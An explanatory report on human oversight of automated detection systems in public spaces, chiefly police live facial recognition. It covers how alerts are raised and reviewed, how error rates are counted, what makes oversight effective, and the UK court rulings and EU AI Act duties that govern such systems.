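# Human oversight of automated detection systems in public spaces: what it requires and how to verify it

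## How public-space detection systems raise alerts and where people come in

An automated detection system is software that analyses live camera images of a public place and flags people, objects or behaviour to staff. The best-known kind, live facial recognition, compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of face images of people the deployer (the organisation using the system) wants to find. Police forces use it to look for suspects and people under court orders. Shops use it to recognise known or suspected thieves, and nightclubs to recognise barred customers, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a paper from the UK's interior ministry. Human oversight of such a system means deciding whether and where to switch it on, judging what it flags, stopping it if it performs badly, and examining the results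 later.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales as users of live facial recognition in March 2026. Earlier Home Office counts differed. On 4 December 2025, it published a consultation paper that put the number at ten and a guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), that put it at "at least 13". Police in London made 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026, according to *England* (2026) by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments between 22 June and 31 October 2026, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

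### From a face to an alert, and from an alert to a conversation

Suppose a man walks through a railway station where the police have put up a facial recognition camera. The camera covers a wide view, but his face will be sharp enough for comparison only in a smaller part of it. The College of Policing, which writes the professional guidance for police in England and Wales, calls this part the "zone of recognition" in *Terminology* (2022). The sharpness required depends on the product. The supplier of 15 fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, cites a requirement of 80 pixels between the eyes in its own case study, as reported in Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*.

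The software finds the man's face in the video frame and turns its features into a string of numbers, called a template. It has already done the same for every picture on the watchlist. It then compares his template with each of those and calculates a similarity score for each pair. The deployer has chosen a threshold in advance, and POST gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the setting in some police systems. The score is the software's measure of how alike two pictures are, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that they show the same person. If every score is below the threshold, the software deletes the man's template at once and nobody looks at the comparison. If any score is above it, the software raises an alert.

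Whoever sets the threshold decides the balance between wrong matches and missed ones before a reviewer sees any alert. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but makes the system miss more wanted people.

The alert shows a camera image and a watchlist image on a screen, and a reviewer, whom UK police call the operator, compares them. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a railway pilot, asks staff to consider whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings might have distorted the result, for instance because the person was looking down or the light was poor. In a deployment from a van, the staff are close to the crowd. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police monitored lamppost cameras remotely while other officers waited in the street, so the operator depended on the pictures and on colleagues for a sense of the scene.

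A watchlisted person keeps walking while the system raises an alert and staff respond to it. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines recognition time as the average time between a watchlisted person passing the camera and the alert. Acting on the alert always takes longer, because the reviewer has to assess it and pass it to an engagement officer, who is on the ground and decides whether to approach.

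British Transport Police tell their officers that an alert should not lead automatically to an approach, though the force generally expects one if the review supports it. The officer then speaks to the person and tries to establish who they are. An alert alone does not justify arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further checks first. But if the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait, the officer may use police powers and complete the checks as soon as possible afterwards. The encounter may end in an arrest or a check on court-imposed conditions, or the officer may find that this is the wrong person. The officer reports the result to the reviewer, who keeps a log of all alerts.

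The order of these steps matters because the last check burdens the passer-by. The Western Australia Police Force says officers check every alert before taking any action. Its trial produced nine incorrect alerts, and the commissioner, Col Blanch, told reporters that officers spoke to and questioned the person each time but made no arrests, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). If both statements are accurate, the check on the images stopped none of the nine errors, and officers discovered them by approaching people who were not on the list. In the force's own outline of the procedure, officers engage the person to verify the alert.

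### When the alert is about behaviour or an object

Much less information is public about systems that flag what people do or carry. The Home Office consultation gives an example of what such software could do, but does not link it to an actual deployment. In the example, software analyses people's movements on live CCTV at a known suicide hotspot, and a police station receives an alert when somebody repeatedly paces the area.

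The early steps behind that alert are familiar. A camera films a woman, the software analyses how she moves, and if the movement fits the pattern closely enough, it sends the alert. Someone at the station watches the footage and decides whether to send help. But this system needs no watchlist, and the reviewer has no other picture to compare with the footage.

When reviewing a face match, the reviewer decides whether two images show the same person. The reviewer may get it wrong, but an identity document can settle the matter minutes later. When the software flags a woman for pacing, the reviewer can see that she walked up and down, but the footage may not show whether she is in danger or waiting for a late friend. The software can correctly detect pacing but wrongly treat it as a sign of danger, and it's not obvious whether to count that as a false alert.

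"Loitering" and "aggression" are harder still, because applying either word requires judgement. Two reviewers can watch the same ten seconds of footage and disagree about whether a shouting match between friends is aggressive, without either being demonstrably wrong. Before measuring how often such a system errs, a deployer must define the event in writing, for example by specifying how long someone must stand still and where. A different definition would give a different error rate.

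Objects fall somewhere in between. A reviewer can usually see whether there is a bag on the platform, but again has to interpret whether someone has abandoned it. The Home Office's example of object recognition is a search through recorded footage for a jacket of a particular colour and style, where the reviewer at least has a description to check against.

### Live alerts, recorded images and handheld checks

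Police also use face matching in two ways that are not live, and public statements about "facial recognition" often run them together.

In a retrospective search, which happens after a crime, investigators compare a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera with stored custody photographs. The Home Office says police in England and Wales run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained member of staff judges whether any of them matches, and an investigating officer makes further checks. Reviewers have time because they don't need to decide before someone walks out of range, but they can still make mistakes. POST reports that retrospective software was implicated in the wrongful arrest of a man in January 2026.

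In a handheld check, an officer photographs one person with a phone and compares the picture with custody images. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that the Metropolitan Police have begun a six-month pilot with 100 officers, who must first exhaust other reasonable ways to identify the person. The officer already has a reason to deal with this person and uses the software to help identify them. In live recognition, the software first picks someone out of a crowd, and staff who had no prior reason to notice that person must quickly decide whether it picked correctly.

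For the same reason, readers can learn little about one use from a test result for another. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* gives success rates for two different algorithms doing different jobs: 99% for finding a person in the national database when a correct match is there, and 89% for recognising a watchlisted person in live use.

### How to count the errors

A false alert is an alert about someone who is not on the watchlist, or about an event that did not happen. A missed match occurs when a watchlisted person passes and the system raises no alert. Three measures build on these errors, and a small invented example shows how much they can differ.

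Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system flags nine of those ten, along with ten people who are not on the list.

- The true recognition rate is the share of watchlisted passers-by whom the system correctly flags: nine out of ten, or 90%.
- The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by everyone scanned: ten out of 10,000, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: nine out of 19, or about 47%.

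A system that wrongly flags only one passer-by in a thousand can still be wrong in more than half of its alerts, because people who are not on the watchlist vastly outnumber those who are. The 0.1% rate in the example is not extreme, since the College of Policing says a force should keep the rate at or below that level in most scenarios.

Recent police figures are much better than that, but the error rate still depends on the measure used. Western Australia Police Force report a rate of 0.00065%, which is their nine incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. As a share of the 292 alerts, the same nine come to about 3%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the risk to an average passer-by, while the second is closer to what a reviewer needs to know when an alert appears.

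London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to POST. The British Transport Police pilot had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one false alert and no correct ones, a result that the campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is also a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, but precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 99.5% for the Metropolitan Police and zero for the pilot. One alert is far too few to judge a system by, but the comparison shows that the public cannot tell from a false alert rate alone what share of alerts were correct.

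The railway result could mean that no wanted person walked past, or that some did and the system missed them. Police cannot tell which from ordinary operation, because the system raises no alert when it misses someone. To measure the true recognition rate, a force has to put known people, such as police staff, on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd.

Alert statistics also depend on who decides that an alert was "true". The College of Policing separates a true alert, where staff judge from the images that the two faces match, from a confirmed true alert, where an officer has spoken to the person and established the match. An unconfirmed true alert rests on a reviewer's opinion, so if the reviewer was mistaken and no officer spoke to the passer-by, a false alert is counted as true.

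Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants a stricter measure of error. He argues that the error rate will be known only once the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested in the trial, Infobae reports. This seems to mix two questions, because a court may acquit someone whom the system identified correctly, and that would not make the alert false. His objection does hold against anyone who presents a low false alert rate as proof that the arrests were justified.

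### Four points at which people can intervene

People can step in before a deployment, at each alert, during the operation as a whole, and afterwards. Operators' public assurances tend to focus on the check at each alert, which can correct only some problems.

Before a deployment, a senior officer approves the place, the duration and the watchlist. British Transport Police require that officer to consider whether less intrusive methods would work, and staff must compile the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the start. This is the main opportunity to ask whether someone belongs on the list. If a court had withdrawn a man's warrant but his picture was still on the list, the reviewer would correctly find that the faces match and send an officer to stop someone whom the police have no reason to stop.

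When the software raises an alert, the reviewer and the engagement officer can reject it, but they can do nothing about people the software missed.

During the operation, somebody has to look for patterns across alerts, which a reviewer who handles each case separately may miss. For example, a run of false alerts in the late afternoon may come from low sun on the lens, and crowding can increase both false alerts and missed matches. British Transport Police therefore have an on-site commander review performance at intervals and report to a more senior commander, who can suspend or end the deployment.

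Afterwards, the deployer can compare results with expectations, and outsiders can examine the organisation as well as the software. British Transport Police must hold a debrief within 31 days and publish the threshold, the number of alerts and the false alert rate. An outside audit can find problems that a count of false alerts would not reveal. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the UK's data protection regulator audited London's Metropolitan Police and found that the force did not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record how many staff had completed it.

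Deleting data to protect privacy limits later checks. British Transport Police delete the biometric data behind an alert within 24 hours of the deployment, and the camera footage within 31 days, unless an investigation, a complaint or an approved test requires them to keep it. They keep the log of alerts and decisions for longer. An auditor who arrives two months later can read that a reviewer accepted a match, but may be unable to see the two faces the reviewer compared.

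## What makes human oversight meaningful

Legislators often call for human oversight without defining what good oversight is. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Seven of them call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defines it precisely. A deployer can meet such a vague requirement by having someone sit in front of a screen.

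Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a harm only if four conditions are met: they can do something about it (causal power), they know when and how to do it (epistemic access), they are in a fit state to act (self-control), and they want to act (fitting intentions). If any of these is missing, the oversight is ineffective.

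The conditions apply to any AI system, from factory robots to university admissions software. For a detection system, they have to be practical for a reviewer who may have ten seconds to compare two faces.

### The four conditions when a reviewer has seconds

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. For a reviewer, this means that a rejection reaches the officers before they act. If a man walks at 1.5 metres a second towards a station exit 30 metres beyond the camera, he reaches it in 20 seconds. If the software alerts the officers and the reviewer at the same moment, and the reviewer needs 15 seconds to reject the alert, the officers may already be talking to the man. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to influence what happens a "pseudo-option".

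An auditor can check whether the reviewer has causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens, by comparing the time the reviewer rejected each alert with the time officers approached the person, if they did. The auditor can also check what officers do before the reviewer has answered. If they approach unless told not to, the software has in effect made the decision whenever the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

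Reviewers sometimes need to do more than reject single alerts. A reviewer who sees five false alerts in ten minutes needs a way to pause the system, or to reach somebody who can. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has given them a list for assessing their own oversight. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal power for operators to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

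Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the software turns a face into numbers, but needs to know how it tends to go wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks monitoring into three questions that fit an alert screen well: whether the right information is available, whether the person notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The screen may not show the age of the watchlist photograph, or may show it in small grey type that nobody reads in ten seconds. Or the reviewer may read that the photograph is nine years old and not realise how much a face can change between 16 and 25. For an alert about behaviour, the reviewer also needs the footage from just before the alert, because a man running across a concourse looks less suspicious if a train has just been announced.

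It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the similarity score. The EDPS checklist includes displaying confidence scores. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a machine's output can act as an anchor, drawing people's attention to whatever agrees with it, and note that the benefits of confidence scores seem inconsistent. One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the output. This is only partly possible with a face alert, since the reviewer sees the two pictures only because the software has matched them. A deployer could still hide the score until the reviewer has answered.

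Self-control here means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of somebody who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Alert review can be just as uneventful. The Western Australian police trial averaged about three alerts per deployment, so reviewers there presumably spent much of their time waiting. An alert will get their attention, but they may be busy with something else. The EDPS lists two signs that an outsider can look for: a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during review. Where alerts are rare, the second probably matters more.

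A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to prevent wrongful stops as well as find wanted people. An auditor can't observe intentions directly but can examine what the job rewards. For example, reviewers may have to write a report when they reject an alert but not when they confirm one. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may not override a system if they expect to have trouble explaining why. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that operators may also hold back because they fear the system will prove right. A sergeant who praises arrests and never mentions false alerts also encourages reviewers to confirm alerts, even if nobody is acting in bad faith.

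Tedious work can also weaken reviewers' good intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee software that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role and a sense that they were contributing. A few workshops on exam grading can't establish how police reviewers feel, but the time per item was fairly similar in both settings.

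Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't think speed rules it out. Somebody who hits the stop button because a factory robot is about to injure a worker has made a real decision in a fraction of a second. The example applies less well to face alerts. The person at the stop button can see the danger and prevents it by acting on reflex. A hurried reviewer's reflex may be to press "confirm", and they can see that the system has flagged the wrong man only if they take the time to compare the pictures.

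### One alert, two reviewers

At 5.40 on a winter afternoon, the software flags a man walking into a station, but he is not the man in the watchlist photograph. The similarity score is 0.63 and the threshold is 0.6. He is looking down at his phone, and the photograph is six years old.

In the first version of this story, the alert goes only to the reviewer, who decides whether to pass it on to officers. Reviewing is her only task, and she started 40 minutes ago. The screen shows both faces at the same size, with the date of the older picture. She knows that this camera produces doubtful matches when people look down. After eight seconds she notices that the ears have different shapes. She rejects the alert and picks "features differ" from a menu, and the man catches his train. Her supervisor reads the rejections every week to learn about the camera, and doesn't penalize anyone for them.

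In the second version, the alert reaches the reviewer and the officers at the same time. The reviewer is also handling the radio. The last 30 alerts were correct, as far as he knows, and he has to fill in a form to reject one. He clicks "confirm" after two seconds. Officers stop the man at the ticket barrier, ask him for identification and let him go a few minutes later with an apology.

Either way, the force can say that "a human makes the decision". This is true in that a person looked at the alert and could have pressed another button. By the EDPS's reasoning, however, the second decision was in effect automated, since the reviewer accepted the match mainly because a machine had produced it. The EDPS describes a similar police case. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in northern England introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody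 or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool's recommendation.

The two reviewers would be even harder to tell apart if the man had been the wanted one, because both would have confirmed the alert and the log would show the same result for each. Most alerts are correct when the software works well. If 97 in 100 are correct, a reviewer who confirms every alert is right 97 times. Reliability also makes carelessness tempting. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system performs well, and that a long run without bad consequences can make this a habit.

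A reviewer who rarely rejects alerts may have a very accurate system or may be accepting alerts out of habit, and finding out which requires test alerts with known answers. Some regulators' guidance treats decisions as automated if people agree with the machine too often. Green thinks that calling for more overrides is the wrong remedy, and that if nobody trusts a system without them, the deployer should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS similarly advises institutions not to put a system into use while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

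### From one reviewer to the whole organisation

Sterz and colleagues describe what a person needs to oversee a system, while Gaube and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement around that person. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks sufficiently. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the role and trained them for it, so an officer who happens to glance at the screen doesn't count. They judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The two accounts should usually lead to the same conclusion about a given reviewer, but applying Sterz and colleagues' four conditions requires facts about the reviewer's situation, while applying Gaube and colleagues' definition requires some sign that fewer people come to harm.

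The framework also allows for three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is for a person to take over when the software fails, the second is for the person to detect the software's errors, and the third is for the person and software together to do better than either could alone. Alert review needs at least error detection. Joint performance also matters, because a reviewer who rejected every alert would prevent every wrongful stop but would never find anyone the system was looking for.

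Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear. At a station, the reviewer and the engagement officer do this. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over days or weeks and making changes in response, such as adjusting the threshold or moving a camera. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People in each layer have to pass on what they find. If a reviewer notices that most false alerts concern young women, she can reject each alert, but she can't retune the software. The same errors will continue unless someone with the authority to act on her notes reads them.

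The framework includes a template for recording who does what, which its designers tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. None of these cases involves cameras in public places, but the hiring case revealed a risk that could also arise there. Two people had formal oversight duties, and filling in the template showed that neither might take responsibility. Similarly, a reviewer might forward a doubtful match because the officer will check it in person, while the officer approaches with confidence because the reviewer has already checked it. In a small shop, the problem may instead be that one guard receives the alert, judges it and confronts the customer, with no colleague to disagree.

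Gaube and colleagues accept that some systems cannot be overseen effectively by anyone. They think that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI components interact, and that such systems might need built-in limits before anyone uses them. But they leave open how designers and regulators should respond where meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

One reviewer who receives 240 alerts an hour has 15 seconds for each, without a break, and training won't add time. The deployer can raise the alert threshold, shorten the watchlist or add staff. If none of this makes the workload manageable, it is sensible not to deploy the system, and the EDPS's advice on frequent intervention also suggests this. Adding reviewers won't catch missed matches, because they raise no alert.

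### The case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that better conditions would make most human oversight effective. His first argument is that the great majority of the research he reviewed suggests people are bad at judging algorithms' outputs, accepting wrong ones and overriding right ones. His examples include London police officers who greatly overestimated how often live facial recognition was right. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but does not remove it.

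His second argument is that politicians and the public are more willing to accept a system that makes many mistakes if they believe a person will catch them. Agencies and vendors can then praise the software for outperforming people and, when critics bring up its errors, point to the people who supervise it.

The people who oversee a system can also be blamed for its errors. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, made during an investigation rather than in a live alert. The three companies behind the system blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the two officers should have investigated more thoroughly. But the force's leaders had chosen the software, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

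The four conditions help to identify who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, which they distinguish from legal responsibility. On this view, a reviewer who had two seconds, a tiny picture and no way of reaching the officers in time was not morally responsible for the wrongful stop, and whoever designed the job is more likely to be. People seem to feel this difference themselves. In the drone study reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

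Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies rather than let software act alone. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show by experiment that people can provide the oversight expected of them. Researchers would first test lay volunteers, because such studies are quick, and then the practitioners who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring its staff after launch. For a police force, this would mean testing its own reviewers on true and false alerts before the first deployment and publishing how many false alerts they caught.

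Defenders of oversight reply that people supply things software lacks, starting with context. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, sharply criticises human oversight of general-purpose AI but defends it for narrow tools. The person overseeing a narrow tool doesn't have to check how it works, only whether its output makes sense in a wider context that they know about. For example, an officer on the concourse may see at once that the flagged man is a head shorter than the wanted man.

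Human oversight also allows for discretion. Even if the match is correct, the officer can decide to wait if the man is carrying a small child through a dense crowd. Green acknowledges that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation and that people expect officials to respond to their circumstances. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, says meaningful oversight makes institutions more accountable, helps them find bias and makes decisions easier to contest.

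Sterz and colleagues call the research results mixed and warn against dismissing human oversight outright. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

These replies work better for the officer on the ground than for the reviewer at the screen. The reviewer compares two cropped faces, with little context to add and hardly any room for discretion, because the pictures either show the same person or they don't. Even for the officer, the replies are about what people could contribute. Green asks whether they do, and only evidence from the particular job can settle that. His demand for proof before deployment is therefore compatible with most of what the defenders value. Testing would take time and money, and laboratory results may not hold on a wet night outside a football ground, but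 a deployer who tells the public that the check works should be able to explain how they know.

### People who never trigger an alert

Some critics object to the scanning itself, which happens before any human review. The Western Australian trial produced about one alert for every 4,700 faces scanned. The system finished comparing all the other faces before a human could intervene, so even a perfect reviewer would have made no difference to those people.

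Green argues more generally that even ideal oversight, which would correct inaccurate and biased outputs, could not prevent the harm of a system that expands surveillance or violates human rights. This limit holds whatever one thinks of facial recognition. He adds that better review could give a harmful system more legitimacy, because critics would find it harder to argue against something with good quality control. He may be right about the politics, but this is a poor reason to leave reviewers badly equipped, since more people would be wrongly stopped in the meantime.

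How well a reviewer compares two faces doesn't settle whether facial recognition should be used in a public space. Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to a ban, because supporters can still argue that the software deletes unmatched templates at once, that the people on the watchlist are dangerous, or that less intrusive methods have failed. Critics can answer that nobody should have to pass an identity check to walk through a town centre, and that people who fear the cameras may stay away from a protest or a clinic.

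That leaves the approval before a deployment, when someone with the power to refuse must decide whether finding these people justifies scanning this crowd. Green also proposes that the public or its representatives decide whether an agency may use the technology at all. He cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval before using it.

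Human review of alerts can't help justify the intrusion on everyone who walks past the system. Deployers often set out a system's risks to people, and the measures against them, in an impact assessment. Alert review belongs there as a measure against stopping the wrong person. If a deployer also lists it as a measure against the intrusion on passers-by, that intrusion still has no safeguard.

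## What laws and official rules require

Under English law, scanning a person's face interferes with their right to privacy, even if the software deletes the result at once. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) restated the reason, which the High Court first gave in 2019. Photographing people in the street does not by itself interfere with their privacy, but live facial recognition also extracts data that can identify each of them and compares it with a watchlist. The police therefore need a legal basis for scanning the crowd as well as for stopping anyone the software flags.

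Legal requirements for human oversight depend on where a system is used and who deploys it. The European Union already strictly limits live facial recognition by police, and its detailed duties on human oversight start on 2 December 2027. Police in England and Wales work under general human rights, equality and data protection law. Ministers have proposed a dedicated law, but by mid-November 2026 they had not introduced a bill in Parliament. The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so the rules vary by agency, state and city.

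### EU limits on police that already apply

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", a term that includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
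- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a fixed list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even when an exception applies, the member state must have passed a law that allows such use, and a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. No one may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output.

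These limits would rule out some deployments by British police. At a defence exhibition in Cardiff in 2018, South Wales Police used a watchlist that included people suspected of minor offences, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). An EU force could not search a crowd for those suspects. The EU rules also require approval from someone outside the police, whereas in Britain a senior officer of the same force approves the deployment.

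The ban covers only live identification for law enforcement. It does not cover a supermarket that looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf, or a police search through recorded footage. The Act treats both as high-risk uses, which it allows under conditions.

### EU oversight duties from December 2027

Those conditions include human oversight, under Article 14. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for biometric systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, giving reviewers a poor screen and no stop button does not breach Article 14, although data protection law may still apply.

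The current text of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, mainly covers what providers must build. It requires them to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things. The Act doesn't explain what these mean for a reviewer at an alert screen, but the likely consequences are fairly clear.

- Point (a): understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. If the provider knows that matches become unreliable when people look down, reviewers need to know it too.
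- Point (b): remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a wrong match.
- Point (c): interpret the output correctly. A reviewer who reads the similarity score as a probability can't do this.
- Point (d): decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Rejecting an alert is an override.
- Point (e): intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. This matters when a reviewer sees a run of false alerts and suspects the camera.

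The list unevenly covers the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. Points (a) to (c) concern what reviewers know, and points (d) and (e) what they can change. Hardly anything in the list concerns whether reviewers are alert enough to decide well, or whether their job rewards them for rejecting a doubtful match. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much oversight a small deployment needs.

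Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A security guard who has to phone head office before pausing the cameras probably lacks that authority. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues and enough time per alert, but the Act sets no figure for either. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

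For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Approaching a customer because of a match is presumably acting on the identification. If so, the guard's conversation with the customer can't count as the second check, because both confirmations have to come first. The Act's preamble makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may belong to different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate checks.

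The rule that two people must confirm a match doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Where the exception applies, police might need only one person to confirm a match before officers stop and question somebody, while a supermarket would still need two before a guard approaches. Legislators may have wanted police to be able to act quickly, but police can also do more than a guard can to the person they stop, so the exception removes a safeguard where a mistake may do more harm.

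Systems that flag behaviour or objects are harder to classify under the Act. The two-person rule covers only identification, and software that detects an abandoned bag is generally not high-risk. Software that infers aggression from someone's face or movements may be high-risk, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions. A deployer might argue that its product only detects visible movements, such as a raised arm. The legal duties for two products that do almost the same thing could therefore be very different, depending on what the provider claims they infer.

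The Act will also require remote identification systems to produce logs that auditors can inspect. Under Article 12, these logs must record when the system was in use, which reference database it searched, the input behind each match and who verified the result. Deployers must keep them for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, however, the Act covers systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, and it gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

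### Bridges: a human check doesn't settle the question of bias

The AI Act does not bind British police. In the leading British case, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in 2017 and 2018. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in part in August 2020.

The court found that the force's rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient. But it rejected the argument that the two deployments interfered disproportionately with Bridges' privacy. The judges therefore did not ban live facial recognition, and police could resume using it under better rules.

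The most important part of the judgment for human oversight concerns the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies might lead to discrimination. Bridges argued that South Wales Police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The High Court had been impressed by what it called a failsafe, under which officers would stop someone only if two people, at least one a police officer, had decided to act on the match.

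The Court of Appeal held that checking individual matches was not enough to meet the duty, which concerns how an authority reaches a decision about a policy. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying a stranger, and that English criminal courts warn juries about this. Bridges complained that the force had not found out whether its software was biased, and the force could not find that out by reviewing alerts.

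The force had tried to show that there was no problem by having one of its officers review 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. Of those alerts, 208 were false. Only 18% of the alerts for women were correct, compared with 34% for men, but many of the women's false alerts matched two people on the watchlist whose faces had very generic features. Of the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European", almost the same share as among the correct alerts.

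The court did not accept this as an answer, because he didn't know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. An invented example shows why that matters. If 99.5% of a crowd is white and 98.5% of the false alerts concern white people, everyone else makes up 0.5% of the crowd but 1.5% of the false alerts, three times their share.

The court held that the force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though there was no evidence that it was and the court did not say so. The duty continues for as long as the force uses the system, and the force can't delegate it. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data confidential did not release the force from this duty. An auditor can therefore ask a police force what it knows about error rates for different groups, and it is not enough for the force to reply that an officer checks every match.

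### What the High Court decided in 2026

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

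The judges asked whether the policy constrained officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Holgate and Farbey explain the test by comparing two earlier cases on stop and search. The European Court of Human Rights had found one such power unlawful because an officer could use it on a hunch. The UK Supreme Court upheld another power because its use required evidence for a reasonable belief, a defined area, a time limit and a written record. A broad power can therefore be lawful if clear rules govern it.

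A UK court found the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition lawful. The policy allows deployments in crime hotspots, for protective security operations such as those at major events, and where there is specific intelligence that a suspect is likely to appear. According to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*, the court relied on these defined uses, the detailed rules for watchlists and the role of senior officers in overseeing deployments. The human oversight that mattered legally in this case was therefore mainly the approval before a deployment.

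Nobody asked the court to decide whether reviewers catch false alerts, so the ruling doesn't show that they do. The judges described officers comparing the two images after an alert, but only as part of how the system works. They also stressed that the merits of facial recognition were not their concern. The claimants did not argue that its use was disproportionate, and the judges said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds". They declined to speculate about the future effects of permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) likewise finds that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

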